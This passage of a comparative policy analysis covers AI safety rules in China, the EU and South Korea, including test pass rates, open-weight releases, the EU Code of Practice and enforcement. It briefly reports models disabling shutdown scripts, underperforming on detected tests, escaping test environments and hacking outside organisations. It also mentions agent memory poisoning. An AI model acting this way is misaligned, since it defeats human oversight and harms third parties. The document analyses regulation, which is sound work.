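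Even a huge random sample of questions would be a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because an attacker keeps trying until something works, and one success may be enough. The pass rate also gives every failure equal weight, so a sexist joke and a workable method for producing a pathogen each lower it by 0.1 percentage points. The list of 31 risks doesn't specifically mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, though an assessor could include them under national security or content that other laws prohibit.

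### Whether the authorities can enforce it

CSET says it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The privacy rule supports this doubt. Assessors sample at least 4,000 training items, and every item that contains personal information must have consent or another legal basis. If just one training item in 1,000 contained personal information without either, a sample would have less than a 2% chance of passing. A company that trains on much of the web could hardly pass unless assessors interpreted "another legal basis" generously.

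A company must organise an in-house safety assessment after every "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important". A company that changes its model every few weeks has an obvious reason to call most changes minor.

Still, an inspector can check a numerical threshold. If a company reports a 93% pass rate and an inspector gets 84% with the same questions, sampling error can't explain the difference. An inspector who disagrees with an ethics committee about social value has no comparable evidence. Thresholds are easier to check for the model's answers than for its training data, where the inspector depends much more on the company's own records of what it collected and rejected.

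Customers can test less than inspectors can. They can question the public chatbot, but its filters prevent them from measuring the raw model, to which the 90% rate applies. Anyone can download an open-weight model, however, and repeat the test.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese policy documents cover the dangers that the standard largely omits. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses autonomous hacking, models that deceive their testers, and the loss of human control. TC260 published it on 14 September 2026 under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

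The framework divides risks by source. Some come from the technology itself, such as false answers, poisoned training data or faulty chips. Others arise when people use or misuse it, and the rest are wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. The framework recommends technical and management measures for all three kinds.

It then grades risks by a system's setting of use, level of intelligence, and scale of use. Higher grades should lead to stronger precautions. Grading principles first appeared in the 2025 version, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. This approach can distinguish between two uses of one model, such as a game character and an assistant that controls factory equipment, which a threshold based on training compute would treat alike. But regulators may not know the setting or scale of use until long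 after training.

The framework emphasizes the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's files. It groups these risks under permissions, planning, tools and memory. An agent with excessive permissions might open files it doesn't need. An attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory, which would affect its decisions long after the attack. An appendix sets out a separate risk management framework for agents. GB/T 45654-2025, by contrast, mainly tests the content of answers and has no pass rate for an agent's actions.

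On loss of control, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task. Other models deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 recognises that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This also applies to the standard's pass rates. The framework also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or manage.

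In general, the framework calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, through monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Companies have no legal duty to follow it, and the authorities can't penalise anyone merely for ignoring it.

Such guidance may become more important later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that the previous version could serve as a technical reference and a foundation for future policy, partly because so many influential institutions had contributed. GB/T 45654-2025 developed this way, from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 to a national standard 14 months later. The framework's sections on agents could follow the same path, but someone would first have to define a pass-or-fail test for "under human control".

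### The Cybersecurity Law and a general AI law

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI that promises state support for research, data and computing infrastructure, along with better ethics rules and stronger safety supervision. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the clause is mainly a policy signal. It creates no new binding duties for developers and doesn't directly address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

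The newsletter describes the clause as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. This approach is quicker and lets regulators adjust the rules for each product. However, it leaves duties scattered among ethics committees, the CAC and other authorities, and no single law covers a powerful model from training to withdrawal.

China has no general AI law, but scholars have drafted proposals. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, labeled in its full title as an expert draft for suggestions. Neither the legislature nor the State Council commissioned it, as Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Experts' drafts were still under discussion in October 2026.

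The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which the provider of a software-based generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous. A company that had skipped the standard's tests might find it harder to argue that it had been careful, so the standard could carry some weight in court even though it is only recommended.

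### Open-weight models

Registration and many of the standard's safeguards apply to a service. Filters, monitoring staff and the suspension of abusive users don't come with a model's weights. A company that downloads an open-weight model and builds a public chatbot on it in China still has to register. But a criminal who runs the same weights privately doesn't have to, because this isn't a public service, and the system doesn't cover users abroad.

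When a developer releases a model's weights, its training to refuse harmful requests comes with them, but TC260 acknowledges that users can remove that training and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their safety mechanisms are harder for outsiders to audit than those of open models.

A developer can respond by removing dangerous knowledge before release, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched the model in October 2026 and released the weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed cyberattack-related material from the training data so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals can't recover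 knowledge that the model never learned, though a determined user with the right data could still teach the model that knowledge.

Moonshot compared versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

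The cuts had a modest effect, removing fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points by which the score would otherwise have risen over Kimi K3. The model probably learned much of its hacking ability from ordinary programming material, since someone who can find and fix a flaw already knows much of how to exploit it. Removing that material too would have damaged the coding skills that Moonshot was selling.

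Government tests confirm that the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is capable. NIST, the American standards agency, had found that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on a target in 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the new model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). AISI had not previously seen an open-weight model reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

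Moonshot deserves credit for the cuts, but it chose what to remove, designed the main test and decided that 81% was low enough. GB/T 45654-2025 sets no limit on hacking ability, so it had no rule that could have overridden those decisions. A competitor that made no cuts could have passed the same content tests and released a more dangerous model.

Chinese officials have so far accepted this risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of Kimi K3 and two other leading models that Beijing did not consider it too dangerous to distribute them openly. Cheung and Wang give several reasons for the policy. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones, and open release lets developers around the world improve their models. Domestic chipmakers can adapt their products to published weights. Government agencies and banks can also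 run a model offline, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off.

An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale. A model with nearly three trillion parameters is hard to run, but a hacker trying to enter one company's network doesn't need to serve millions of users and can rent the necessary machines.

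In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. CAC's registration, by contrast, applies to public services but not to weights. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports, so it may do little to slow open release.

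Companies already have to register certain transfers while the ministry prepares the final rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state media, which says DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. This registration is separate from registering public chatbots with CAC.

Some Chinese scholars want to go further. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed that developers need only file basic open-source technology with the authorities, while frontier technology would undergo a security assessment and the most sensitive technology would normally stay closed. Huang Li would ban releasing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. That ban would probably cover Kimi K3.1 Pro even after Moonshot's cuts. Cheung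 and Wang found that none of these ideas had reached legislation as of August.

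## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

Unlike registration in China, publishing a model's weights in Europe gives the developer legal duties for the model itself. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. The duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

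### Two tiers of duties

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. In one of the Commission's examples, a small model trained with 7.5 × 10²² FLOP falls just below that threshold. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which EU law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

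| | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²³ FLOP, as a guideline | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the Commission |
| Duties | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content | All of these, plus model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
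| Free open-source models | Exempt from the two documentation duties | No exemption |

Under the basic tier, a hospital that builds its own tool on a model gets more than a company's announcement, because the developer has to tell it what the model can and cannot do. A hospital that buys a finished product has no such right under these rules and depends on what the seller passes on.

To count as systemic, a risk must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. Training compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses such a risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and that the Commission can change the criteria as technology develops. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold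 as posing systemic risk.

The detailed rules for this tier were written on the assumption that they would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A statement from their drafters, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. It asks the Commission to raise the threshold or to consider thresholds based on what a model can do. Otherwise the AI Office may have to read risk assessments for many ordinary models while it is trying to watch the most capable ones.

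### From four duties to a procedure

Article 55 of the Act states the four extra duties so broadly that a company could claim to have "assessed" a risk with either a two-page memo or a year of experiments. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in more detail how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, was one of the chairs responsible for that chapter.

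Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company with a new model first identifies the model's risks. Four must always be included: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also consider a longer list that includes public mental health, privacy and discrimination. It then writes scenarios for how each identified risk could lead to harm.

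The company also sets limits, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. Each tier must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the current model's abilities. For cyberattacks, the company might choose "breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help". It must add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users may find ways around its filters.

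The company then tests the model for dangerous abilities. Its testers have to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw these out, and they need adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also have to reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. China's national standard has no comparable test of dangerous abilities.

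If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It can filter requests, train the model to refuse, or limit access to vetted users, and then it assesses the risk again. It must also protect the model's weights from theft. The minimum standard includes defence against a group equivalent to about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This duty does not apply if a more capable model is already available to download, since a thief would gain little.

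The company sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model. In the report, it explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The public gets a summary, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

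The procedure is much more specific than Article 55, but the company still chooses its own limits. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions about releasing their models. A company could even loosen a limit after seeing a bad result, though it would have to record the change and the reason. Officials who read every company's framework are better placed to notice an unusually generous limit than customers, who see at most a summary.

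Most of these rules probably wouldn't apply to the companion chatbot from the earlier example. If its model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Safety and Security chapter doesn't apply. If the chapter does apply, the Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. That description poorly fits a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent without anyone intending it. The company would have to consider public mental health, but could decide that the risk wasn't systemic.

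### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code instead sets fixed deadlines for the first report, which a company may miss only in exceptional circumstances.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
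| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it, while the root cause analysis can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submits a final report within 60 days.

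The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from when the harm occurs. A company that monitors its agents closely may therefore have to report within days of an attack, while a careless competitor might not find out for a month and still meet the deadline. To prevent this, the Code requires companies to track incidents continuously, but an official would have to prove that the monitoring was inadequate, which is harder than checking whether a deadline has passed.

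### When a company can skip outside evaluation

For each systemic risk, the company must have both its own staff and independent evaluators test the model. The independent evaluators cannot depend on the company financially or take instructions from it about their conclusions. The Code allows two exceptions.

A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant tests, apart from trivial differences, and must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. This exemption works well for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but it should almost never cover a company's most capable new model, since higher scores are usually the reason for releasing it.

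The company can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the exception to the AI Office.

This second exception could matter a great deal, because few people can competently test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the companies employ many of them. Evaluators also need secure systems and must agree to protect trade secrets. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. A shared list of approved evaluators would make it much harder for a company to say it had found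 none.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to its most capable released version, and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It cannot retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

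Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the Code doesn't change a company's legal duties. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. Under Article 55, a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, unless it follows a European standard that covers the same duties. Meta therefore still has to assess its most capable models and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to follow the Code's steps or meet its two-day deadline.

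In practice, signing the Code changes how the AI Office treats a company. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more questions, and more detailed ones. That gives companies a reason to sign, but an official who trusts a signatory too readily could miss that it isn't following the Code.

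### The powers since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. It now has a series of increasingly severe powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents, test results and explanations | Yes, since 24 August |
| Model evaluation | Test the model itself or appoint experts, with access to source code if needed | None |
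| Corrective measures | Require the company to comply or reduce a risk | None |
| Market restriction | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. A company can also be fined for obstructing an investigation, even if its model turns out to be safe. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini cites refusing an information request and blocking an evaluation as examples.

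The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before evaluating its model or ordering a change. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This could produce a result much faster than a court case lasting years. It could also let a company avoid a fine by promising something vague, so the wording of the first few commitments will matter.

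The Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. With the power to evaluate models, officials no longer have to wait for permission once a model is on the EU market. But the Act doesn't require companies to get the AI Office's approval before release, and the Code lets them submit a model's full report as late as launch day. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the report up to 15 business days later, with a shorter version in the meantime. By then millions of people may be using the model, or may have downloaded it if its weights are open.

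### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which partly meets a request that the Code's chairs made in 2025.

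Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, what the Commission had asked AI companies. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also put questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Anyone can check whether such a summary exists, so even the simplest duties seem to have been widely neglected while nobody could enforce them.

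If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and ignoring that one risks a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says, though, that the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

A harder case followed in the autumn, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Citing the same report, Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) says that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission confirmed the requests in November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked both companies about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU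 was affected, and what they had changed since. A panel of independent scientists, appointed in June, helped write the questions. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the agents' escape, which happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin think this exemption means the Act doesn't apply to testing. Virkkunen disagrees and considers the rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

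Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, a test on a model that is already on sale is arguably not research "before" it reached the market. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens when a company builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that uses its best unreleased model to write the company's software may therefore already have duties, while one that only tests the model may not. This distinction will be difficult to apply at a company where agents do much of the research and testing.

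If the lawyers are right, the Act has a gap where some of the most dangerous behaviour has occurred. A company that signed the Code would still have promised to manage risks during development, but the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the Act.

### The size of the AI Office

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. Its AI safety team had 38 people, which is the closest public figure for the number of technical staff working on advanced models. Another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

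The Code's chairs had asked for 100 people in the safety unit alone, and for faster hiring and higher pay. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited experts from leading AI companies even though it has no regulation to enforce. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A team of 38 can read the reports of a dozen companies but could hardly also evaluate several leading models each month, since each evaluation needs separate expertise in biology, hacking and other fields. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but it would be recruiting from the same small pool as the companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

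Fines also carry political risks. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. Most of the companies the AI Office would have reason to fine are American.

### The 2026 amendments and the Grok case

The AI Act also regulates particular uses of AI, such as helping to decide who gets a job, and most of the changes in 2026 concerned these uses. An amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028. Companies with existing image and text generators also got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output. The package did not change the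 duties for general-purpose models or the August enforcement date.

The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In January 2026, manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material had appeared on X, showing why such a ban might be needed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its AI tool Grok that month under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms.

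The Commission made this choice partly because in January it could not yet enforce the AI Act's model rules. The Digital Services Act had bound the largest platforms since 2023, and the Commission had already used it to open proceedings against X, TikTok and others. It also allows higher fines, up to 6% of turnover.

The AI Act would have been poorly suited to dealing with non-consensual intimate images even if its powers had been in force. The Safety and Security chapter, which X had signed, mentions such images only as an example of a risk to consider, not as one of the four compulsory ones. A company could follow the whole procedure for weapons and cyberattacks and still conclude that the images were not a systemic risk. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, let the Commission ask directly how the platform handled illegal content already spreading.

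The older law therefore covered a serious harm that the new one largely missed. But its strictest duties apply only to very large platforms, so a small website selling the same kind of image generator would have escaped them. The new ban closes that gap. The Grok case suggests that rules for large AI models cannot replace rules for the services through which people use them, and that regulators may act faster with a law they already know how to enforce.

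### Whether the Code goes too far

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. For example, the Code, which is voluntary, adds a demanding requirement for outside evaluation. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate and adversarially test their own models, but it doesn't mention independent evaluators.

Industry critics of an early draft also argued that frequent reports would take safety engineers away from their work, and that outside evaluators would get far more access than was normal. The drafters made some concessions, and a company now has to reassess its safety framework every 12 months instead of every six. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code's instructions for compliance and audit structures may clash with how companies already divide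 responsibility, and that questions such as the criteria for reporting an incident remain open.

The Code is legally voluntary, so a company that finds it excessive can decline to sign and prove compliance in its own way. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the Commission has said it will question non-signatories more closely.

Bengio and others who favour outside checks reply that companies should not grade their own work. A company's staff choose the limit, run the test and decide whether the model has passed. Bengio and his fellow chairs wrote independent evaluation into the Code and called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. In November 2026, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further in an open letter described by Uuk. They argued that the most demanding duties still depend on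 companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results.

Meta has the better argument about the text of Article 55, but its critics are more convincing on evidence. Without an outside evaluator, the AI Office would have little besides the company's own measurements, and 38 people cannot repeat many of them. Even the Code's evaluators test only the model and don't examine whether the company followed its safety framework in the months before release. The Code calls for outside assurance on that point only "as appropriate", whereas Illinois requires such audits.

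## South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act are general laws on AI, and both governments wrote them partly to help their own AI industries grow. South Korea's act caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000, and Japan's imposes no fines. By comparison, the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

South Korea's parliament merged about 20 competing bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed in December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles on building up the industry and 10 on ethics and trust.

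### Ethics principles and voluntary committees

Article 27 of the Act provides for national ethics principles, which the government announced in August 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) lists three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles, including privacy, fairness, accountability and safety. The advice most relevant to the companion chatbot's main problem is that developers should guard against excessive reliance on automated systems.

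Companies face no sanction for ignoring the principles. An industry official told the newspaper that developers already had to do most of these things. The government plans to add guidance based on real cases and sector-specific checklists that companies complete themselves.

Under Article 28, a Korean company or research body may set up an ethics committee to check whether its work follows the principles. It decides most of the committee's make-up, but must include an outsider and members of both sexes. Because the committee is optional, a company that fears a refusal can choose not to create one. In China, organisations doing sensitive AI research must have a committee and can't start a project without approval.

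### High-impact AI

South Korea's Act places stricter duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and are used in an area the Act lists. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives ten: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add more by decree.

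A diagnostic system that a hospital wants to buy would probably qualify. Its supplier needs a risk management plan, a way to explain the system's results, measures to protect users, and a named person to supervise it. The supplier must keep records for five years and publish the main points, except for trade secrets, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's guide, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The hospital can therefore read a summary, but nobody outside the company has to check the documents behind it.

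The companion chatbot isn't clearly on the list. Because it is generative AI, the company must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label what the chatbot produces. Even these duties may not apply if the use of AI is obvious. A lonely user already knows the companion is a machine, so the notice would change little.

Each company decides whether its own system is high-impact. It can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its decision, which normally takes 30 days and can be extended once by another 30. Companies should also try to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment is voluntary, but government agencies must give priority to products that have had one, so companies that want public contracts have a commercial reason to do it.

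The scope of South Korea's AI Basic Act is still unclear. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won warns about banks that build their own loan-screening AI. The Act covers businesses that "provide" AI, and such a bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally. A rejected applicant might then never learn that AI was involved, and so not know to challenge the decision. Kang says the law should rule out this argument, but doesn't claim that it would succeed. A developer that kept its most capable model for internal use could try the same argument.

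### The largest models and foreign companies

Article 32 sets separate safety duties for the largest models. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The article doesn't require outside evaluators or set a deadline for reporting an incident.

The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that officials chose the figure with American rules in mind. By the standard estimate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach it:

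10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹⁴ tokens

South Korea's duties apply only if a model exceeds the compute threshold, uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. A Korean official may have to establish the last two points, whereas EU law presumes that a model above the EU's threshold poses systemic risk unless the company successfully argues otherwise. A model that could help someone make a pathogen threatens the right to life, so it should qualify, but a reluctant developer could use the wording to dispute this.

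The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world met the standard in September 2025, though the government expected some to meet it soon. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that was then at a fifth of the compute threshold would have reached it within a year. Some current models very probably exceed the threshold, but the ministry isn't known to have named any model as covered.

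South Korea's Act may reach further than the EU's in one respect. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, points out that the Korean Act has no exemption for scientific research or testing before release. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. If an agent broke out of a test in California and harmed a Korean company, its developer couldn't rely on a research exemption like the one lawyers are debating in Europe.

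Many of the developers that matter most are foreign, so Article 36 requires the larger ones without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, gives three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year;
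- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

The representative submits the safety results for large models and deals with the ministry on high-impact systems. The draft decree would also have required a representative for any company that officials had asked for documents after an AI incident. The final version instead requires one for a company that the ministry has already fined for ignoring an order, which comes much later. A representative can also be merely nominal. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes foreign companies appointing unrelated third parties under Korea's privacy law, until parliament tightened that law in 2025.

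### The fines and the grace period

The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order the company to stop or correct a practice. For most duties, it can impose a fine only after the company has ignored such an order.

| Duty | Applies to | If the company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a service uses AI | High-impact and generative AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
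| Appoint a local representative | Larger foreign companies | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Label AI-generated content | Generative AI | Order first, then a fine |
| Manage risks, explain results, keep records | High-impact AI | Order first, then a fine |
| Reduce risks and report to the ministry | Models above the compute threshold that meet the other criteria | Order first, then a fine |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | High-impact AI | No penalty |
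| Set up an ethics committee | Anyone who wishes to | No penalty |

A company can be fined immediately for failing to tell users about its chatbot, but a developer that never assessed whether its model could cause a catastrophe gets a chance to correct the failure before it is fined. Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) confirms that, for high-impact AI, the chance to correct comes before the fine.

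Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, considers the maximum fine too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies. Alphabet shows how small it is. Since 3% of its annual turnover is more than €9 billion, the whole is more than €300 billion. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, and 30 million won is roughly €17,200:

€300 billion / 31.5 million ≈ €9,500 per second

€17,200 / €9,500 ≈ 1.8 seconds

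South Korea's flat cap on fines is hardest on small companies, which are the least able to cause a disaster. A single maximum fine could take 10% of a year's revenue from a start-up that earns 300 million won. Alphabet earns the same amount in under two seconds, and 1,000 maximum fines would equal about half an hour of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine for Alphabet is more than 500,000 times higher.

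Most companies don't face even this fine yet. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), but it granted a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines. It can still investigate and fine companies in serious cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, but isn't known to have done so. Ministry documents cited in an IAPP article describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

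### What has changed since January 2026

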